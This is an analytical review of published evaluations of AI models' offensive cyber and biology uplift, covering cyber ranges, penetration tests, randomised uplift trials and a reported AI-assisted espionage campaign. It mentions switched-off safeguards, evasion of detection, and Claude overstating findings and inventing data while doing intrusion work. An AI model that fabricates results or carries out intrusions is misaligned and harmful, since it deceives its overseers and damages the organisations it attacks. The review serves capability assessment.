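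Some news coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A comparison with human attackers would require people to attack the same network.

The models can't have succeeded by recalling memorised answers, because the network was new, they were the first to attack it, and they couldn't search the web. But they did use general knowledge of operating systems, network protocols and cryptography. AISI writes that they also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

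The token budget mattered here too. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens. The fastest run cost $50, which would cover about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the lower budget in AISI's first comparison on The Last Ones, all 12 successful runs would probably have failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also call for caution, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

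The results also make the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look as large as possible, because Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. On CyScenarioBench, a broader set of multi-step scenarios, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. A single network with a single objective gives all-or-nothing results, so a model that falls just short scores the same as one that never gets started.

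### How much the conditions helped the models

GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes on this network, even though it succeeded 12 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. More importantly, every run attacked the same network in the same configuration, so a mistake in the setup could have helped all of them. The 12 runs are good evidence that the model is reliable against Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could break into.

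Because of an error in the network's configuration, the models could reach certain internal systems from the start. AISI had meant to keep those systems out of reach until the models had taken over other machines. The models still had no login details. AISI says that they in effect began from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a position inside the network.

This is the most important limitation of the test. The runs don't show that either model could have broken in from outside. The error also weakens the description of Zero Energy as a network with no easy way in, because AISI had accidentally left an opening. Real companies make similar mistakes, and a model that exploits one is doing what an attacker would do. But how often companies leave such openings is separate from how well a model attacks a network without one.

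The comparison with The Last Ones mostly holds despite this problem, because that range also gives the model initial access. Starting from inside, the strongest model in April completed a weakly defended network with a planted route in three of ten attempts. In November, two models took over a more secure network with no planted route on every completed attempt. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is. It also hasn't yet tested other companies' models on it, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is specific to OpenAI. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

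AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect to repeat the result. OpenAI said it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access.

Safeguards of this kind won't protect anyone once open-weight models reach the same level. The NCSC expects that to happen during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The forecast relies on the lag AISI has measured between open and closed models, but AISI warned in its comparison that the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

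The lack of defenders affects the result in a different way. Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system watched for alarms or responded to them. In a company with a security team, someone might have noticed the intruder and cut off its access. They would have had more than 15 hours to do so in the median run. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but a company would have to monitor its network to detect them.

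The runs on Zero Energy also don't show how well the models could avoid detection. A model that knew it would lose its access if detected might work more slowly and quietly and fail more often, or it might turn out to be good at hiding.

The network was also weaker than a fully up-to-date one because AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security, which keeps some sensitive data, including certain login secrets, apart from the rest of the system. These protections didn't work well on the simulated machines, which ran inside other simulated machines.

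The machines also ran with security patches from before September 2026, so when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, flaws that Microsoft and others had fixed in the meantime could still have been open. This probably mattered less than it sounds for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treated flaws published from June onwards as later than that model's training data, and the model had no internet access, so it would have had to find any flaw made public in the autumn for itself.

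Zorz lists further differences from a real company. The simulated network is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security. It also has no employees and none of the forgotten old systems that build up over the years. A small network is easier for a model to search, but it has fewer mistakes to find and, in this case, no employees to trick. The objective was to take over an administrator account, which doesn't show that a model could find valuable research, copy it out unnoticed or keep its access for months.

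Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or guidance from a human expert could improve them. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might recognise a dead end sooner than the models or supply access from outside.

The NCSC does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. This second judgement goes beyond what AISI tested, since Zero Energy contains no real company. It is still a reasonable inference, because a company that neglects basic security is an easier target than Zero Energy in most of the respects that AISI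 controlled.

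## Current products with no planted flaw

In the published tests closest to a patched real environment, a model tries to break into current software, a current device or an organisation's own systems. Nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find, so nobody knows beforehand whether the task is possible. If the model fails, it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing within its reach. A confirmed success is easier to interpret because it shows that a real system was vulnerable. AISI's Zero Energy range also had no planted route, but AISI built that network itself for a fictional company.

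### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a large test of this kind, with challenges on physical phones, routers, databases, and everyday software such as programs that process images or spreadsheets. Each challenge specifies the system, the objective and the model's starting position, including its tools and budget. In one phone challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another, it can reach the phone only by text message. The phone's normal protections stay on where the test equipment allows. Irregular doesn't tell the model which weakness to look for, but a program can still confirm success because reaching the objective reveals a hidden string.

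Irregular also leaves markers that reveal partial success. On one phone, it installed an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to access. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective.

Testers who plant a flaw know how hard it is to exploit. With no planted flaw, Irregular has to predict the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how closely people have scrutinized the code and how many flaws they have found in it over the years. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

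Current products also keep changing, so Irregular records the exact versions and settings in a dated snapshot. It warns against comparing one model's June run with another model's September run, even on the same snapshot, because flaws in the products may have become public in between.

Some of the targets are old versions with a known flaw, which Irregular includes to test exploitation separately from discovery. The published scores combine these with the rest, so the number of challenges a model solves is not the number of new flaws it found.

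### The same model on three suites

In September 2026, Irregular published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber and two other private suites, the Atomic Challenges and CyScenarioBench. Each Atomic Challenge is a self-contained task that tests one skill. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios in which the model must carry out a whole operation against a simulated organisation. Irregular says these organisations can include internal websites, monitoring tools and simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them.

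| Suite | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, network attack simulation | Average success rate | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | Average success rate | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | Average success rate | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

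Depending on the row, Sol succeeds nearly every time or about one time in seven. Much of the difference probably comes from how much of the work the test builders had already done. A scenario such as a cyber range leaves more decisions to the model than an isolated task does, but the builders have still left weaknesses for it to find. On a current product, the model may have to find a flaw that everyone, including the manufacturer, has missed.

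Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar pattern in older models. Success on Irregular's hardest isolated tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn, but the models still did badly in open-ended environments.

Models have since improved quickly on the scenarios too. Epoch AI collected the CyScenarioBench scores that several developers had published by June 2026, and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Astra's score of 59% came three months later.

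The evasion tasks don't fit the pattern. In security, evasion usually means getting past tools that detect attacks. Astra did worse on these isolated tasks than on the long scenarios, and it did only slightly better than Sol. It solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and because it never failed in the other two areas, the two it didn't solve must be evasion tasks. Astra's large gains elsewhere therefore came without much improvement in evasion. Most tests wouldn't show this because they have no defenders to evade.

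The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because the first four rows average over attempts and the last counts challenges solved. Sol solved six of the ten scenarios at least once, and Astra solved nine. Counting scenarios this way raises Sol's score from 27% to 60% and makes the drop from scenarios to current products much larger than it appears in the table.

Irregular also did not match the suites for difficulty. It rates its scenarios on a separate scale, designed to cover a full operation, and a hard isolated task may be harder than attacking an easy product. Every scenario has at least one route to success, but some FrontierCyber challenges may have none, so the highest possible FrontierCyber score is unknown. The results are good evidence that a model can do very well on isolated tasks and still fail against most current products. They can't show how much of the fall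 in scores comes from realism, difficulty or impossible challenges.

### Results by difficulty

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

If the predictions were accurate, scores would fall from Easy to Hard. Sol's scores barely change, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular says any single prediction may be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite, where individual errors should average out. But here whole difficulty bands are out of order, so the labels "Medium" and "Hard" are weak evidence of how difficult a challenge is.

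Astra's improvement extended beyond the Easy challenges. The percentages are consistent with a total of 86 solved challenges only if there were at most about 65 Easy ones. Astra solved at most about 41 of those, so more than half of its successes were on challenges that Irregular had rated Medium or Hard.

The zeros on the Elite challenges are weaker evidence than they look. If Sol had its usual 15% chance of solving each of the seven, it would still fail all of them about a third of the time. Astra's zero is stronger evidence, because with the 39% chance it had on Hard challenges, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. The Elite challenges are therefore probably harder, but even a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would score zero about one time in 20.

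Irregular describes three of the unknown flaws that Astra found. One, in the latest release of a widely used database, let Astra run its own code on the server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. The third let Astra run code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Against a normal installation, Astra would have needed another flaw to get out of the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the tests ran without public internet access, so Astra could not have looked up these flaws.

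OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench produced similar results on a smaller scale. Its 22 targets are programs that run code, read files or filter network traffic, and the maintainers knew about only one of the flaws. Astra, working with the source code, broke into ten targets and Sol into one.

### What "hardened" meant

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the same month, OpenAI reported that Astra had built working attacks on a "hardened browser and operating system". The two statements concern different targets and conditions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

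OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents (additional agents working for the main one). The experts watched the runs for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra's first browser attack worked after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. Opening a single web file in the browser was then enough for Astra to run commands on the computer, outside the sandbox. Against the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement describes a combination of several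 flaws in this attack, while its system card describes a single flaw in the final exploit.

The experts' help was therefore small, but it mattered in the browser test. They checked results rather than helping to find flaws. Without their check of the first result, the run would have ended with an attack on a version that the public doesn't use. An attacker working alone would have to do that checking or get the model to do it.

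Neither company fully defines "hardened". OpenAI withheld the products' names and detailed settings because some systems may still have the flaws. For the browser, the final target was at least the official release with its normal protections. Irregular's "fully hardened" probably refers to the Elite challenges, since OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work mentions both in the same sentence. Some FrontierCyber objectives go well beyond either of OpenAI's objectives. One starts with only an incoming text message and ends with control of the phone, even after it restarts, though Irregular doesn't say which band that challenge is in.

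The conditions also favoured success in OpenAI's tests. Astra had a large team of subagents there, and it had web access, which it didn't have in Irregular's tests. OpenAI mentions "several" such evaluations but describes only two, and doesn't say whether Astra failed any of the others. The two successes prove that Astra can sometimes defeat current, well-protected software, given a day or two and access to the source code, but they don't give a success rate. FrontierCyber does give one, but seven Elite challenges are too few to rule out the kind of success that OpenAI's experts saw.

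### Professionals and agents on a live network

In a test with a hidden string, a mistaken claim of success is easy to detect, because the submitted string is either right or wrong. A search of a real system usually produces a list of reported flaws, and someone has to find out which are real.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of such mistakes. With permission, the team tested a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. It paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. It also ran several existing agents and its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to subagents and a separate component checks each report before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

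| Tester | Reports | Confirmed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

About 3% of the professionals' reports were false alarms, compared with roughly a third of the agents'. The professionals' 69 confirmed reports covered 49 different flaws, because several people found the same flaws. Three other agents reported nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled while exploring the network.

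The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall on a score that rewards serious flaws and technically difficult work. It came third by number of confirmed flaws, behind two professionals with 13 each. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and outscored five of the ten people. These costs exclude the time people spent on false alarms and the time of the researcher who watched every agent throughout and could stop it.

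In some false alarms, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the mistake at once, but ARTEMIS couldn't operate graphical programs. For the same reason, it missed a way to take over a Windows machine, which eight of the ten professionals found. It reported minor problems on the same system and moved on. Working through text also helped ARTEMIS once, when both versions exploited a flaw in an old server. No professional managed to exploit it, because their browsers refused to open the server's page.

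Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them in at least one trial, which suggests that it had struggled mainly to recognise what to look for rather than to exploit the flaws. This is the reverse of what happened in V8, but it fits the BountyBench results, in which agents did far better once they had a report of the flaw.

The scaffold mattered far more on the live network than on puzzles. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, its overall score was 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The existing agents tended to stop early (Codex in under 20 minutes) and mostly reported what an automatic scanner would find. A puzzle ends when the model has the answer, so it doesn't test whether an agent keeps looking.

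The university checks its network for vulnerabilities every month and sets deadlines for fixing them, but each of the ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave system or administrator access. These flaws included outdated servers and weak or default passwords. An organisation can therefore be much easier to break into than the current products it runs, so results from FrontierCyber may understate what a model could do against a typical network.

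The university's IT staff knew about the test and helped the attackers by letting through actions they would normally have blocked. But the attackers had only ten hours, while professional tests usually last one or two weeks. The study tested ten people and ran each version of ARTEMIS once, so the exact ranking could easily be due to chance. All the models date from 2025.

### False alarms in code and cloud searches

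Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms, though few studies publish a count. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos Preview includes one for curl, a data-transfer program that experts have checked unusually thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. That error rate is high, but five reports are too few to show how the model does on other code. The maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on curl, so there may have been little left to find. They considered four false alarms a small number, and the security company Cloudflare also reported few false alarms.

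Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of three to 13 months. It found less clear evidence about the model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic had given selected companies early access to the model so that they could secure their software. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than the model's greater ability to find flaws.

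Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage may be in separating real flaws from false ones. A model that can build an exploit can check a flaw it reports by running the exploit. This ability would make its searches more useful even if it found no more flaws than its predecessors.

A British government trial shows why that sorting matters. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to search their published code for flaws. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical, including one that could have let an outsider run code on the system that builds and deploys an important public service. The organisations fixed all the critical findings and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the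 407.

The 407 includes problems that departments already knew about and had contained by other means, so it is not a count of new, exploitable flaws. The Centre doesn't say how many flaws were confirmed or how many were false alarms. It does say that the models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. One team used six AI stages in sequence, each challenging the one before, and a person still checked every line. The £13,000 doesn't include that person's time. The trial searched code rather than attacking running systems, so it can't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

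AISI tried both approaches on the same target, a staging copy of its own cloud research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports "several" real problems but gives no totals for confirmed findings or false alarms. A review of the source code produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" problems, but many were less serious than the model had claimed or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. This method took the least effort to start but the most human time overall, because only engineers who knew the system well could sort the reports.

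The other two methods let the model act on the running system, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. Both gave more conclusive results. They uncovered a mistake that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data through a chain of five steps. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

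The staging copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials.

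## Trials that measure whether AI helps people do the work

In the execution tests described so far, the model did the work itself. A person can also do the work using a model's advice. That person may ask the wrong questions, miss a mistake in the answer or give up early, so the model's own score doesn't show how much difference its advice would make.

Uplift trials measure that difference, ideally by deciding at random who gets AI and who has only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

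These trials need a group without AI, because good advice makes no difference to someone who could have found it anyway. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts who didn't know which people had used AI rated some of the AI-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's instruction. But the radiological field was the only one where the team confirmed that the model had made plans materially better than people could produce with public tools. The high ratings alone would have suggested a much wider effect.

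Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. According to SecurityBrief, the training site Hack The Box found that its lower-ranked teams were 12.5% slower with AI than comparable teams without it, while mid-level teams gained the most. If the teams chose whether to use AI, the weaker ones may have turned to it because they were already struggling. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups.

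### RAND's trial of cyberattacks

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical skills, with some of the latter having a background in security. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was fairly large for this field, compared with the 62 employees Meta studied for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024).

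The participants tried to carry out three attack chains from start to finish. The chains covered network operations, taking over an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, whatever their skill level.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, which shows that the models of 2025 didn't turn these participants into capable attackers. But a chain that almost nobody finishes is a poor test for smaller amounts of help.

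On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and a rough calculation shows why. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would then extend roughly 20 points on either side of the estimate, so the true gain for novices could be anywhere from nothing to nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even more uncertain.

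The gains for novices were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later step. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed, and the people who succeed with AI may differ from those who succeed without it.

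Refusals reduced the help that participants got. Half of those with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial may therefore understate how much the same models could help someone who got around the safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices in the Boston area worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

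All participants could search the internet, and the team randomly chose 77 of them to also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better. The percentages for individual tasks were calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

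| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting, a preliminary task | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

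Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The main result is also based on only nine people who succeeded, and one more success in the AI group would have tied the two groups.

Several secondary results favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. They succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with an interval from one to 11 days. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tasks they compared, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

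People with AI also tended to get further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so these results largely repeat each other and are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. In a statistical model that allows for this overlap, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

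After seeing how few people had succeeded, the team combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave novices modest help with individual tasks, but not enough, or not consistently enough, to get more of them through the whole sequence.

### The same models on virology questions

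The models in the laboratory trial had done very well on knowledge tests. One of them, o3, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article by one of the trial's organisers for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list.

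Many people expected such scores to carry over to the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

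Hong and colleagues suggest that knowledge tests leave out much of the novice's problem. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the facts that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and may not notice when a model's answer is wrong. The participants' records support this. In molecular cloning, models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

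A lack of tacit knowledge was probably part of the problem too, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A trial on computer-based biology tasks found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and programming problems from eight collections, some with AI and some without, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts working without AI scored 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

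Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They give the overall gain as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. The odds ratio for cell culture, the laboratory task with the clearest gain, was about 1.8.

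The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also differ in how much of the task the model could do for the person. When the task is to answer a question, a novice can succeed by copying the model's answer, and 81% of AI users reported getting direct answers to key questions. The trial is then close to a test of the model's own knowledge. In the laboratory trial, a novice who got a correct answer from the model still had to carry out the experiment.

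The larger estimate also has weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and short-answer work, and the researchers switched them between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Another 47 people did the programming tasks. On one long virology problem, AI made no clear difference. The group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, which probably removed much of what AI could have added. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

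### What a null result can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant means that the difference between the groups was small enough for chance to explain, not that AI has no effect. In a small trial with few successes, chance can explain quite a large difference.

The internet group in the laboratory trial had five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13, more than two and a half times as many, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because only about 6% succeeded, the trial lost most of its ability to detect smaller effects. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance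 of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The trial is much better evidence against the large effect that many people expected than against a smaller one. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. The median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points and the trial's planners had assumed about 22, both well outside that range. Doubling the internet group's success rate would add 6.6 points, which is just inside it.

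| True effect of AI on completing the core tasks | Gain in percentage points | Compatible with the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes |
| Twice the internet group's rate | 6.6 | Yes, barely |
| Median forecast | 15 | No |
| Planners' assumption | 22 | No |

So the trial can support the claim that AI models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but not the claim that they made no difference. Whether doubling a small success rate would matter depends on how many people might try, because a small fraction of a large group can still be many people.

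The participants may also have used the models badly, and a more practised group might have gained more. They had only four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and some hardly used the models. METR points out that such a trial measures a combination of what the model can do and what its users can get out of it.

People who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. More use may not help, but this comparison could also hide a real benefit. The amount of use was not assigned at random, and people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for advice.

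Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in reality. The team supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. A low success rate under these conditions suggests an even lower one for a novice starting from nothing. The trial doesn't show whether AI would help more or less with the parts it left out, such as setting up a laboratory.

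Both RAND and Hong's team tested models from 2025, which are now well behind the best. This is hard to avoid because trials are slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and according to METR, developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper knowledge tests still predict anything useful about people. After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Most of them had badly overestimated the first result, so their second forecast is a poor substitute for another trial.

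### Assistants and agents

In RAND's much simpler follow-up to its hacking trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software for programmers, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, people with AI chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them.

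A person using an AI assistant has to decide what to ask, try each suggestion, report any error messages and judge whether to keep going. An agent can do all of this itself and repeat it hundreds of times. Beginners in RAND's trial seemed to need the most help with getting started, which is no obstacle to an agent that can already use the basic tools.

However, RAND's agents ran newer models than the participants had used and also worked without a person in between. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to give the 2026 models to people as chatbots or run the 2025 models as agents. The cost and time may also be slightly too low, because one model used progress that another model had left on the target system. Even so, anyone who had relied on the first trial's null result to judge what a novice with AI could do would have been badly wrong by April 2026.

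Zhang and colleagues' results show the same problem within a single model generation. On most of their biology tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with AI. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices had access to much better answers than the ones they gave.

A person could also help a model that would fail alone, by noticing a mistake or bringing in outside information. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the questions online, which may explain part of that difference. A trial of assisted people therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an agent can do.

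The results of Hong and colleagues should remain relevant for longer than RAND's because laboratory work usually still needs a person's hands. Hong's results would become less relevant if laboratories automated more of that work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites systems that have already planned and run physical experiments by themselves. A novice with access to one would need far less of the manual skill that the participants in Boston lacked.

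## Attacks outside the laboratory, and how many systems are unpatched

In a test, the evaluators choose the target and decide what counts as success. A real attacker faces whatever defences the victim has, so a confirmed attack is direct evidence of working capability. Most execution tests use unpatched software, and data on real systems help show whether it resembles what attackers find.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

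Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts over the next ten days, and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

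Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations per second. People chose the targets, built the software that divided each attack into small tasks, and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attacking and which data to take.

The percentage depends on what counts as work. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. But the person spent some of those minutes deciding to go ahead with the attack, and the example leaves out the time people spent building the system.

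Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The group had to check everything, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors resemble the false alarms in tests on real systems, but Anthropic doesn't give a count of the errors, so their frequency can't be compared.

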